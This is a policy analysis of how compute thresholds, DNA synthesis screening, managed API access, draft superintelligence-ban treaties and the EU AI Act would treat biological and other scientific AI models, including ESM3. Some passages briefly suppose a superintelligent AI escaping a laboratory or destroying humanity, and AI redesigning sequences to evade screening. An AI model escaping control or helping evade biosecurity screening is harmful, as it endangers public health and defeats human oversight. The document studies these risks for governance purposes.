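The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, set out one approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). The developer assesses the tool's risk, decides what type of access to offer, and checks that users are legitimate. For example, it might let anyone download a low-risk tool, but keep the weights of a riskier one on its own servers and let approved scientists send requests through an application programming interface (API). It can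 then see how they use the tool and cut off anyone who misuses it.

The framework is voluntary and goes against the practice of most developers in the field, who let anyone download their models. It also can't control copies that people already have.

Access through an API can hinder researchers, who may have to wait for approval and often cannot inspect or adapt the model. But NTI argues that an API with proper oversight can make a tool available to more people, and it wants to balance security with equitable access. A laboratory without powerful computers might find a hosted model easier to use than one it has to run itself.

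The developer also has to pay for servers and for staff to check applications. Training compute could help as a first filter here, because an organisation that can afford a training run above 10^23 FLOP can probably afford to host the model as well. EvolutionaryScale, for instance, already sells access to its models. A small university group with a hazardous model would need someone else, perhaps a public body, to host it.

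### Screening DNA orders

A pathogen designed on a computer cannot infect anyone until someone makes it, and many laboratories buy the DNA they need from specialised companies. Gammack describes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* how companies like his check these orders. They compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches something dangerous, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

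In the United States this was largely voluntary until recently. A 2024 framework told federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screened, but companies mostly vouched for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements:

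- Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) with screening software that the standards agency NIST has verified. They also have to confirm who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and store their records for eight years or longer.
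- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole university.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, relays other concerns. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought the minimum length left a gap. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would get enough money for all its new work.

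Congress could close the largest gap. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill (S. 3741) that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill (H.R. 10197) and to cover every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal funding.

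Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has broad support in industry. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in favour of it signed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Their support is not very surprising, since their companies would not have to do the screening, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Gammack explains that companies that screen can lose orders to competitors that don't, so a rule for everyone would protect those that screen.

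American rules may also have some influence abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market, and describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Gammack warns that comparison with known sequences becomes less reliable when an AI model can redesign a sequence to look unfamiliar but keep its dangerous function. Under the new policy, NIST will test the screening software by trying to defeat it, which should help the software keep up with such redesigns if the agency has the funds.

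Screening costs suppliers money and delays some orders, and Esvelt expects it to create a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. But the burden falls on people who order DNA, so a group that only trains models would hardly be affected. Compute has no role as a first filter here, because a supplier usually cannot tell which model produced a design, or whether the customer used one at all, and a dangerous sequence is just as dangerous if it came from a very small model.

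Good screening would lower p for every biological model, including foreign models and those too small for any threshold to cover. The better the screening worked, the less additional harm a low compute threshold could prevent, and the harder it would be to justify one that delays useful research.

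## Exemptions for beneficial science under a ban on large training runs

Proposals to raise or waive a compute threshold for science come mainly from people who want to ban large training runs. A laboratory has little reason to negotiate an exemption if it only has to report its weather model, but a training cap would prevent it from training the model.

Caps also tend to cover more kinds of model than California's SB 53 and the EU's rules, which apply to models partly because of their generality and so leave out most scientific models, whatever their size. A ban can't easily be limited in this way, because developers might design around a narrow definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines AI so broadly that, as it acknowledges, the wording may need refining to exclude spellcheckers. Scher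 and colleagues worry that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by another method. Under a definition that broad, a large scientific model would be illegal unless an exemption covered it.

These bans mainly aim to prevent loss of control, so people who otherwise want a very strict rule may also see little harm in exempting narrow models.

### The limits in the draft agreement

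Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft in November 2025. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt could last for decades, and they accept that governments currently lack the political will for it.

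The draft contains three limits on training:

- It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- It requires prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.
- It prohibits post-training above 10^23 FLOP.

Developers need no permission below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, which appeared in May 2026, gives the same three numbers.

To get approval, a developer must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and estimate the compute it will use. American and Chinese inspectors must then be present at the data centre, and both must agree in writing before training starts. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. During training, a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a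 pause if it finds worrying capabilities.

Post-training is training, such as fine-tuning, that follows a model's main training run. The draft also counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues explain that 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and that anyone can download many of them. Governments could not stop people from using these models, but they could prevent large modifications.

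For some scientific projects, this limit would be stricter than the main cap. Suppose an institute trained a climate model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP before the agreement took effect. It could not add another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the total would be well below 10^24. But with approval, it could train a new model from scratch with 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

The main cap is slightly below the compute used to train models near the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. In a post on its choice of thresholds, MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to create superintelligence, and that even a cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble. It also accepts that setting the cap too low would sacrifice a huge amount of value. Exemptions can recover some of that value without raising the cap for everyone.

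### How the exemption clause works

Article IV(4) of the draft allows the Coalition Technical Body to authorise "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The clause does not mention science in general, so a weather or materials model would have to qualify under the last category. The clause does not define "safe".

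An Executive Council would appoint the Director-General and could recall them. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, and each could veto any exemption. A project would therefore need a favourable judgement from the Director-General, authorisation from the agency, and no objection from either government.

An exemption can allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, it can instead create a presumption that the agency will approve the run.

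It is unclear how much the presumption would help. It covers the agency's approval, but the American and Chinese inspectors can separately withhold their written consent. If the presumption does not bind them, a medical laboratory would face almost the same obstacles as before. The clause also does not mention the limit on post-training or the whitelist, which applies to every run above 10^22 FLOP. A group that invented a new kind of neural network for simulating fluids might have to get it added to the whitelist even after receiving an exemption.

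A mistake about whether an exemption applies could have serious consequences. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. That would include an unauthorised weather model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Other countries could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, cyber or military action against the facility.

Article VIII of the draft is more permissive toward science, but it covers research methods, not the size of training runs. It restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and encourages research on specific applications such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. A scientist could develop a better method for modelling the climate, but would still need an exemption to use it in a run above the cap.

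The May 2026 summary says the exemptions cover specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". It leaves out self-driving vehicles and the category of other safe activities. MIRI probably shortened the list rather than changed the policy, because it calls the summary informal and refers readers to the full report for details.

The same exemptions could work quite differently under the voting rules in a related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same numerical limits but a 15-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats, and all parties to the treaty elect the other ten members. An exemption needs a two-thirds vote, so ten members could approve it over the objections of both the United States and China. If the agency doesn't respond to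 an ordinary application within 30 days, the developer can go ahead, although the agency can extend the deadline. But this version lacks the explicit permission for research on specific applications.

### Narrow models in other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP but has no exemption for narrow systems. The treaty would ban possessing and using models above the cap as well as developing them, so scientists could not keep using existing models above it. States would have to regulate models trained with 10^21 FLOP or more, an amount of compute that 16 Nvidia H100 chips can deliver in less than a day.

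Miotti's treaty lets states add their own rules for particular domains, but not loosen the treaty's limits. A state could be stricter about biology, for example, but could not allow a weather model above the cap. The parties would review the thresholds every year. A future international agency could also lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely, though that condition has little to do with weather forecasting.

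*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, including narrow ones, until an international agreement lifts the limit. Narrowness matters much more below that cap, where the rules would depend on which of autonomy, generality and intelligence a system is strong in. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, meaning expert-level performance at its task, so its developer would need no permission to train it.

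Narrow systems could also be exempt from strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were not at fault. To qualify, a developer would have to show an agency or accredited auditor that the system has a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. In effect, Aguirre asks for proof of narrowness when someone releases or operates a model, whereas the MIRI draft requires that judgment before training.

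*A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction from AI, would direct all frontier AI development through a single international entity and use categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions, according to Aguirre, who also endorses it. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed a national regulator that would prohibit dangerous capabilities, such as unauthorised replication and autonomous self-improvement, and license frontier models above certain compute thresholds. A weather model has none of these capabilities, so it would not need an exemption from the prohibition. It might need one from the licensing requirement if it exceeded a compute threshold, unless the definition of a frontier model already excluded narrow models.

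| Proposal | Training cap | Duties below the cap | Narrow scientific models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 | Possible exemption above the cap, or presumption of approval below it |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | 10^24 FLOP | Approval from 10^22, automatic after 30 days' silence | Same exemptions, by a two-thirds vote |
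| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Regulation from 10^21 | No exemption |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Registration from 10^25 | Same cap, but lighter liability and licensing |

### Which scientific models would need an exemption

Whether a project exceeds a cap depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around $1 million. The times and costs in this table are scaled up from those two figures.

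| Cap | Time on 1,000 H100 chips | Approximate cost | AI models above the cap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | $1 million | 50 to 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 months | $10 million | About 30 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Just over 3 years | $100 million | Probably only the very largest |

The largest version of the protein model ESM3 would need an exemption from a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it slightly exceeds. None of the biological models described earlier would need one at a cap of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A weather or materials model would need an exemption from the 10^24 cap if its developers used the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips for more than 12 days. The European Commission's hypothetical weather model, trained with exactly 10^24 FLOP, would not be prohibited but would still require approval.

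Aguirre thinks that models for scientific prediction are well within his limits. He says AlphaFold, for example, used a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This suggests that specialised tools can be very useful with little compute, but it doesn't show that large scientific models would fit under MIRI's cap, which is a thousand times lower than his.

How computation is counted also matters for science. The MIRI draft counts operations in units of 16-bit arithmetic, so a model that needs 32-bit precision would presumably reach the cap with half as many operations. Aguirre would include the computation used to prepare a model's data. Read literally, this would include supercomputer simulations whose results are used as training data, so a model trained on them could approach a limit even if its own training was modest.

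For most scientists, though, the important threshold in the MIRI draft is 10^22 FLOP, above which a training run needs approval. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000, and MIRI compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Such a cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week but would need two years to reach the cap of 10^24. A doctoral student who wanted to use it for two weeks to train a materials model would therefore need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A presumption of approval that bound the inspectors would probably help far more researchers than permission to exceed the cap.

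### Whether narrow models stay narrow

The case for an exemption depends on the assumption that a model built for one purpose will not acquire the general abilities that the ban is meant to prevent. This is quite plausible for a weather model trained only on temperatures, winds and air pressures. It would not learn to write software or deceive people from such data, however much compute its developers used.

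"Medical technology" describes a use, not a type of model. A program that finds tumours in scans may be narrow, but a system that answers doctors' questions needs to understand a wide range of ordinary language. Its developers might train it mostly on general text and add medical data later. If the agency let that system exceed 10^24 FLOP, it would permit the kind of training run the cap is meant to stop.

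The same problem may affect self-driving vehicles. Aguirre points out that driving is nominally a narrow task, but that driving reliably enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. He also warns that pushing a system's capability very hard tends to increase its generality and autonomy.

Developers may have good technical reasons to start with a general model. Aguirre suggests that someone with a fixed compute budget would probably spend half of it on general training and the rest on making the model exceptionally good at a narrower range of tasks. If a medical project received an exemption for 4 × 10^24 FLOP and divided it this way, by the halfway point it would have a general-purpose model trained with twice the compute the cap allows.

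An exemption for safety evaluations is even harder to justify on the grounds that the model is narrow. Testing an existing model usually takes little or no training. A training run above the cap for an evaluation would presumably create a powerful general-purpose model in order to study it. That might produce useful knowledge, but the argument for allowing it has to be that the laboratory can contain the model.

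A regulator could avoid some of these problems by exempting models according to their training data. Projects using only physical measurements could qualify fairly easily, while projects using a lot of general text would have to meet a higher standard. The regulator would also have to monitor models after approval, because the MIRI draft lets anyone retrain a finished model with up to 10^22 FLOP without supervision. Such retraining is unlikely to turn a weather model into a general-purpose one, but it might considerably broaden what a medical language model can do.

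### Whether the research needs so much compute

Exempting a project from the compute cap is valuable only if the project would achieve much less under the cap. Among protein models, extra compute helped with design but did not reliably help with predicting the effects of mutations, so large training runs may be needed for only some of the problems in a scientific field.

Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by giving up the most powerful AI, because narrow tools can already speed up a great deal of research. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, as saying that existing language models could support 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth. However, Webb's estimate concerns the economy and general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about how much compute a particular science needs. Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would arrive later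 and considers this a real drawback.

Better methods might reduce the cap's burden on science. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold a year. If a scientific field improved at that rate, a project that needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP today would fit under the cap in about a year. The MIRI draft allows research on methods for specific applications, but it could restrict a discovery that also greatly reduced the compute needed to train general-purpose models. Scientific models might therefore improve more slowly than they would without the agreement.

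Applicants could provide better evidence. Before requesting an exemption for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a weather laboratory could train several smaller models within the limits and measure how much forecasts improve with added compute. If the improvement had mostly leveled off by 5 × 10^23 FLOP, there would be little reason to grant the exemption. This test would not work if the important ability appeared only at a larger scale, but it would identify projects that could manage with less compute.

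Governments want to build large models for science. President Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission directs the Department of Energy to create a computing platform for training scientific foundation models on federal research data. The order is good evidence that a government would ask for exemptions, but it does not show that the models need more than 10^24 FLOP. Foundation models are also meant to be adaptable to many tasks, so the most ambitious ones might be the hardest to classify as narrow.

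### What inspectors could confirm

The draft lets inspectors read the training code, examine the data under supervision, and look at the model as it develops. The agency can also repeat part of a declared computation to check that the developer described it honestly. These powers should make it fairly easy to distinguish a model trained on atmospheric measurements from one trained on billions of web pages.

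Mixed datasets would be harder to judge. An inspector might agree that a project's data is mainly medical and still not know whether the remaining text is enough to create broad abilities. The word "primarily" posed a similar difficulty in the revoked American order, but a mistake there meant a missing report, while a mistake under a ban could mean an unlawful general-purpose model. Scher acknowledged in an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that verifiers have difficulty distinguishing benign AI from dangerous AI.

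Medical projects face another obstacle because their data may include patients' records. Scher and colleagues propose access controls and logs to protect personal information, but the agency could reject a project that did not give agency staff enough access. Privacy law in a hospital's own country might prevent it from showing records to foreign inspectors, and companies might hesitate to reveal valuable drug data to inspectors from a rival power. Some of the most beneficial projects could therefore find the exemption especially hard to use.

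Inspectors also need to know which hazard they are looking for, because a narrow and honestly described model can still help someone cause harm. Weather forecasting has few obvious harmful uses, but parts of medical research overlap with work on dangerous pathogens. The agency's power to pause runs with "worrisome AI capabilities" is broad enough to cover misuse, but the exemption clause does not require the agency to assess misuse separately. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and could not act by itself.

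### Whether exemptions would undermine the cap

Opponents can argue that exemptions make no sense under a cap based on uncertainty about which runs are safe. If runs slightly above 10^24 FLOP are known to be safe, the cap is too low, and every country will want to exceed it for projects it considers important. If nobody knows whether they are safe, a good purpose doesn't make them safer, since a superintelligent system that escaped from a cancer laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a technology company.

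This argument is convincing for a medical chatbot but less so for a weather model. The uncertainty behind the cap is mostly about what general-purpose models can do when trained with more compute. Someone can be very unsure about that and still be confident that a weather model will not learn to take over the world. The argument therefore supports strictly testing whether a model is narrow more than refusing every exemption.

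Exemptions could also make the ban harder to verify. Training a large language model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. Under a complete ban, inspectors could slow down those connections so that a data centre could run existing models but not easily train new ones. A data centre with permission to train a large scientific model would need its fast connections restored. Inspectors would then have to check continually that it was training only the permitted model, because a dishonest operator would have a legitimate reason to possess everything needed to train a banned one.

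Supporters can reply that the MIRI draft keeps exempted projects under closer observation than most AI development has ever been. Either government could veto an exemption, and the agency could stop a run before it finished. American and Chinese inspectors would also have strong reasons to look for cheating by each other's laboratories. These safeguards might contain the additional risk if approved runs were few and took place in a handful of data centres.

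The veto is better at preventing reckless exemptions than at protecting useful science. China could block an American drug model to help its own companies, and the draft doesn't require it to give a scientific reason. The 15-member council would make such a block harder, but it could also approve a risky project despite a justified objection from one of the two countries that know most about AI.

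The two vetoes offer the least protection when both governments want exemptions. The United States might seek one for the Genesis Mission while China seeks one for a programme of its own. Each could then agree not to scrutinise the other's project too closely, and smaller countries would have no vote to stop them.

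## How EU law treats specialised scientific models

The bans described above are only proposals, but the EU's AI Act is in force, and it treats specialised models leniently in some respects and strictly in others. Its rules for general-purpose models do not apply to a pure weather model, however much compute the developer used. But the Act lists biological sequences among the criteria for deciding that a model poses systemic risk, and it lets the European Commission impose the strictest duties on some models below the usual compute threshold. It is unclear which of these provisions apply to large protein models, because nobody has settled whether such models are general-purpose.

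### Two steps to the strictest duties

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems. The provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the EU market under their own name, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source providers may not have to supply the documentation.

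The duties most relevant to biological weapons apply only if a general-purpose model also poses systemic risk, which includes the risk of serious harm to public health or security. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission also designate one below that level as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Recital 111 in the Act's preamble describes this power as a complement to the compute threshold, according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

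Both routes apply only to general-purpose models, so a model that is not general-purpose cannot pose systemic risk in the Act's sense, even if it is very dangerous.

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the presumption, for example by showing that the model is much less capable than the leading ones. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider and does not accept safeguards as a reason to drop the classification. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees with the provider, the provider must still report any substantial change to the facts, and the Commission can reverse its decision. The provider of a large medical language model might escape the strictest duties this way, but the Commission would still know that the model existed.

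### Why language matters so much

The Act does not define "significant generality", so the Commission gave an indicative criterion in its July 2025 guidelines. Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including speech and computer code) or generate images or video from text.

The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. It had based the lower figure in its draft partly on models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It later decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover, which helped raise the threshold for every field.

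The training-compute threshold suits language models better than protein models. A protein model with a billion parameters could train on every known protein several times and still be below the threshold.

The Commission favours language because a model can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". In its view, no other type of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Models that generate images or video from text usually do less, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content.

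A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it can only do a narrow range of tasks, and a model that does not meet it may still be general-purpose if it can do a wide range. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, companies still face uncertainty and have to examine their models' capabilities closely.

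Most of the Commission's examples of models outside the rules are hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because its task is narrow. It also excludes models that generate speech, music or sound effects. Models of weather or other physical systems, and models that play chess, do not meet the criterion, and their narrow range of tasks confirms that they are not general-purpose.

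For example, a weather laboratory whose model only produces numbers could use a hundred times as much compute without coming under the rules. If it also trained the model to explain its forecasts in plain language, the model would meet the criterion, and the laboratory would have to rely on the exception for narrow models.

Protein models, like weather models, do not generate human language. But the largest protein models can do many different things with proteins, so their range of tasks is much less obviously narrow.

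### Biological sequences in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP. One criterion is the type of input and output the model handles, and the examples include biological sequences. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) take this as evidence that the legislators had biological risks in mind.

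Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences shows that the legislators cared about biology, but not that they meant to regulate pure protein models. The reference is some evidence that models that mainly process these sequences can qualify as general-purpose, but it also makes sense if only language models can. The Commission could treat a model like Galactica as general-purpose because it generates text, and then consider its biological training when deciding whether to designate it.

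In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a general-purpose model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The Commission might therefore designate a language model partly because that model can operate a protein model, while the protein model itself would remain outside the rules.

### Applying the definitions to ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues test the definitions on ESM3, a family of protein models. ESM3 clearly satisfies one part of Article 3(63), because other programs can use its predictions to rank mutations or select designs for the laboratory.

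It is harder to judge whether specialised scientific models count as general. Under recital 98, models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a lot of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the training data). Even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. But recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of general-purpose models, and the outputs it mentions are text, audio, images and video.

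Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act is ambiguous. ESM3 can create new protein sequences, find sequences that fit a given structure, and predict a protein's structure and function. These could count as a wide range of distinct tasks or as variations on one task within a narrow field. The Act does not specify whether generality within a single field is enough.

Epoch AI answered this differently in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in a "general-purpose" category with leading language models. That label has no legal force, but it shows that "general-purpose" can reasonably describe a model that is versatile only within biology.

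The Commission's guidelines mostly settle the ambiguity in favour of excluding ESM3, because it does not generate human language. Qureshi and colleagues also think ESM3 resembles the excluded models of physical systems. They note that if a music generator that sings lyrics is too narrow to qualify, a model with no human language is unlikely to qualify.

The claim that the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the criterion's compute threshold is probably a mistake, because the figure used to support it fits the largest version. The two versions therefore need separate columns.

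| Test | Largest ESM3 | Open ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Other systems can use it | Yes | Yes |
| At least a billion parameters (recital 98) | Yes | Yes |
| More than 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Probably not |
| Generates human language, or images or video from text | No | No |
| Performs a wide range of distinct tasks | Disputed | Disputed |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| Handles biological sequences (Annex XIII) | Yes | Yes |

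The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues are most worried about the open version. EvolutionaryScale offers the larger versions only through an interface with safety filters. If the Commission dropped the language requirement but kept the 10^23 threshold, the rules would probably cover a filtered version but not the open one.

ESM3 would also have to pass the second step to face the strictest duties. Qureshi and colleagues argue that its capabilities are serious enough for designation. They divide a biological attack into seven stages, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them by experiment. They also point out that the Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, treats biological weapons as a systemic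 risk.

A designation would still be open to challenge, because Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. ESM3 was among the most advanced protein models when it appeared, but it cannot do most of what leading language models can. The Commission would probably have to rely on the word "impact" and show that ESM3 could affect public health as severely as the most advanced models could. That would be difficult, given the dispute over hazard described earlier.

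Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not currently regulate ESM3 in a meaningful way. They cite a January 2025 report by Moulange, Nelson and Wünn, which found that the Act does not easily accommodate foundation models specialised in one field. The Commission's guidelines came out six months later and made such models more likely to be excluded.

### Exclusions for scientific research

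Some scientific models would be outside the Act even if they were clearly general-purpose. Article 2(6), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds in its guide *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that the Act does not cover models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

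A university can therefore train a very large protein model and study it in its own laboratory without becoming a provider. Releasing the model may make the university a provider, because even a free download can count as placing a model on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The *General FAQ* also treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a product to others. A drug company that relied on its own general-purpose model in this way might have duties even if nobody else had access to the model.

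The largest version of ESM3 would not qualify for the research exclusion, because EvolutionaryScale sells access to it. Evo 2 is harder to classify, because its developer, a research institute, could say that it built Evo 2 purely for science, but companies can download the model and use it to develop products.

These exclusions depend on a model's purpose and release, not on how dangerous it is. A small university model that predicts how easily a virus spreads could be more worrying than ESM3 and still fall under the research exclusion. Since universities develop most biological models, many would remain unregulated even under a broader definition of "general-purpose".

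The Commission treats people who adapt a model as providers only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, which would be about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the largest ESM3. This avoids the many near-identical reports that a rule counting inherited compute could cause. But a laboratory could restore a model's missing knowledge of viruses with far less compute, so the rule would not reliably cover the adaptations most relevant to biosecurity.

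The Act reaches further than the revoked American order because it applies to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market. This matters for biology because few of the leading developers are European. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Commission's research service, lists only one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the top 20 developers of biological models.

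### Four ways to bring ESM3 within the rules

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which could be combined:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and then designate it under Article 51(1)(b).
- It could revise the guidelines by removing the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or accepting models that perform a wide range of tasks within one field.
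- The EU could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate a model that meets the Annex XIII criteria even if it is not general-purpose.
- The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, or the proposed Biotech Act.

They consider designation the easiest short-term remedy but would also like the Commission to revise its guidelines. Doing both makes sense, because without the revision a company could object that the Commission was departing from its own published interpretation. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

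Designation would come late for ESM3, because the duties would begin only when the Commission informed the provider, and the open version has been available for download since 2024. Designation would do more good for a future model if the Commission acted before its release.

Revising the guidelines would give developers earlier notice, but the three possible revisions would have different effects. If the Commission removed the language requirement, every weather model above 10^23 FLOP would meet the criterion, and its developer would have to show that it was narrow. A test of generality within one field might also cover a weather model that could predict storms, ocean currents and air pollution. The Commission could avoid both results by limiting the revision to biology.

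Amending Article 51 would be the most direct solution. The Commission could then designate a dangerous small model without arguing about whether it was general-purpose. But Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that legislation takes a long time.

EU export controls cover some biotechnology items but do not list the weights of biological models. Listing them could restrict transfers to other countries but would do little to prevent misuse within the EU.

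In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (2025), Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, suggests two other ways to interpret the existing guidelines. Under one, she argues, the word "language" could include the amino acid sequences that ESM3 processes and generates. The Commission did not explicitly limit the word to human language.

This reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's explanation. The Commission treats language as a sign of generality because a chatbot can use it for tasks as different as discussing history, writing software and planning a project. A protein sequence can encode a great deal of biological information, but it does not give a model the same range of abilities.

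Hopkins' other suggestion is more convincing. The Commission could accept that large biological models are general-purpose under the existing exception for models that do not meet the criterion but perform a wide range of tasks. It would only have to decide that tasks within biology can be distinct enough to qualify, without stretching the meaning of "language".

She would also extend this exception to some narrow biological models because people can combine them. For example, one model might produce a viral genome and another might predict its properties. But a weather model can also supply forecasts to models of floods, crops and electricity demand. If being combinable were enough to make a model general-purpose, very few scientific models would fall outside the rules.

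Hopkins prefers general guidance to designating models individually, because the Commission might treat similar models differently or never learn about some of them. Clear guidance would also let developers learn their duties before training. Biological models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less would still need to be designated for the strictest duties to apply.

### The case for the narrower reading

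The European Commission's main argument for its criterion is that developers need something simple to check. *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives legal certainty as the aim of the guidelines. A company knows whether its model generates language and can estimate how much compute it used, but would find it much harder to decide whether predicting a protein's structure and predicting its function are distinct tasks.

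The Commission also wants to limit the burden on the many organisations that must work out whether the rules apply to them. It admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and may add benchmarks in future. A broader rule based on 10^23 FLOP would still miss the small pathogen models described earlier.

On the concern about science, Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest requirements and that the research exclusion protects academic work. This is a good answer for a university that keeps its model in the laboratory, but a weaker one for a small biotechnology company that wants to sell access to a protein model, because the research exclusion would not help the company.

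The burden would also depend on the tier. General-purpose status alone would mainly require the company to document the model and its training data. Most companies could manage this, but it would do little to prevent misuse. Designation would require safety tests, and suitable tests may not exist. Ruiz Serra and colleagues, who examined 480 biological models, conclude that the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act both presuppose evaluation methods that nobody has yet developed for biological foundation models. A company might therefore have to develop its own tests before it could comply.

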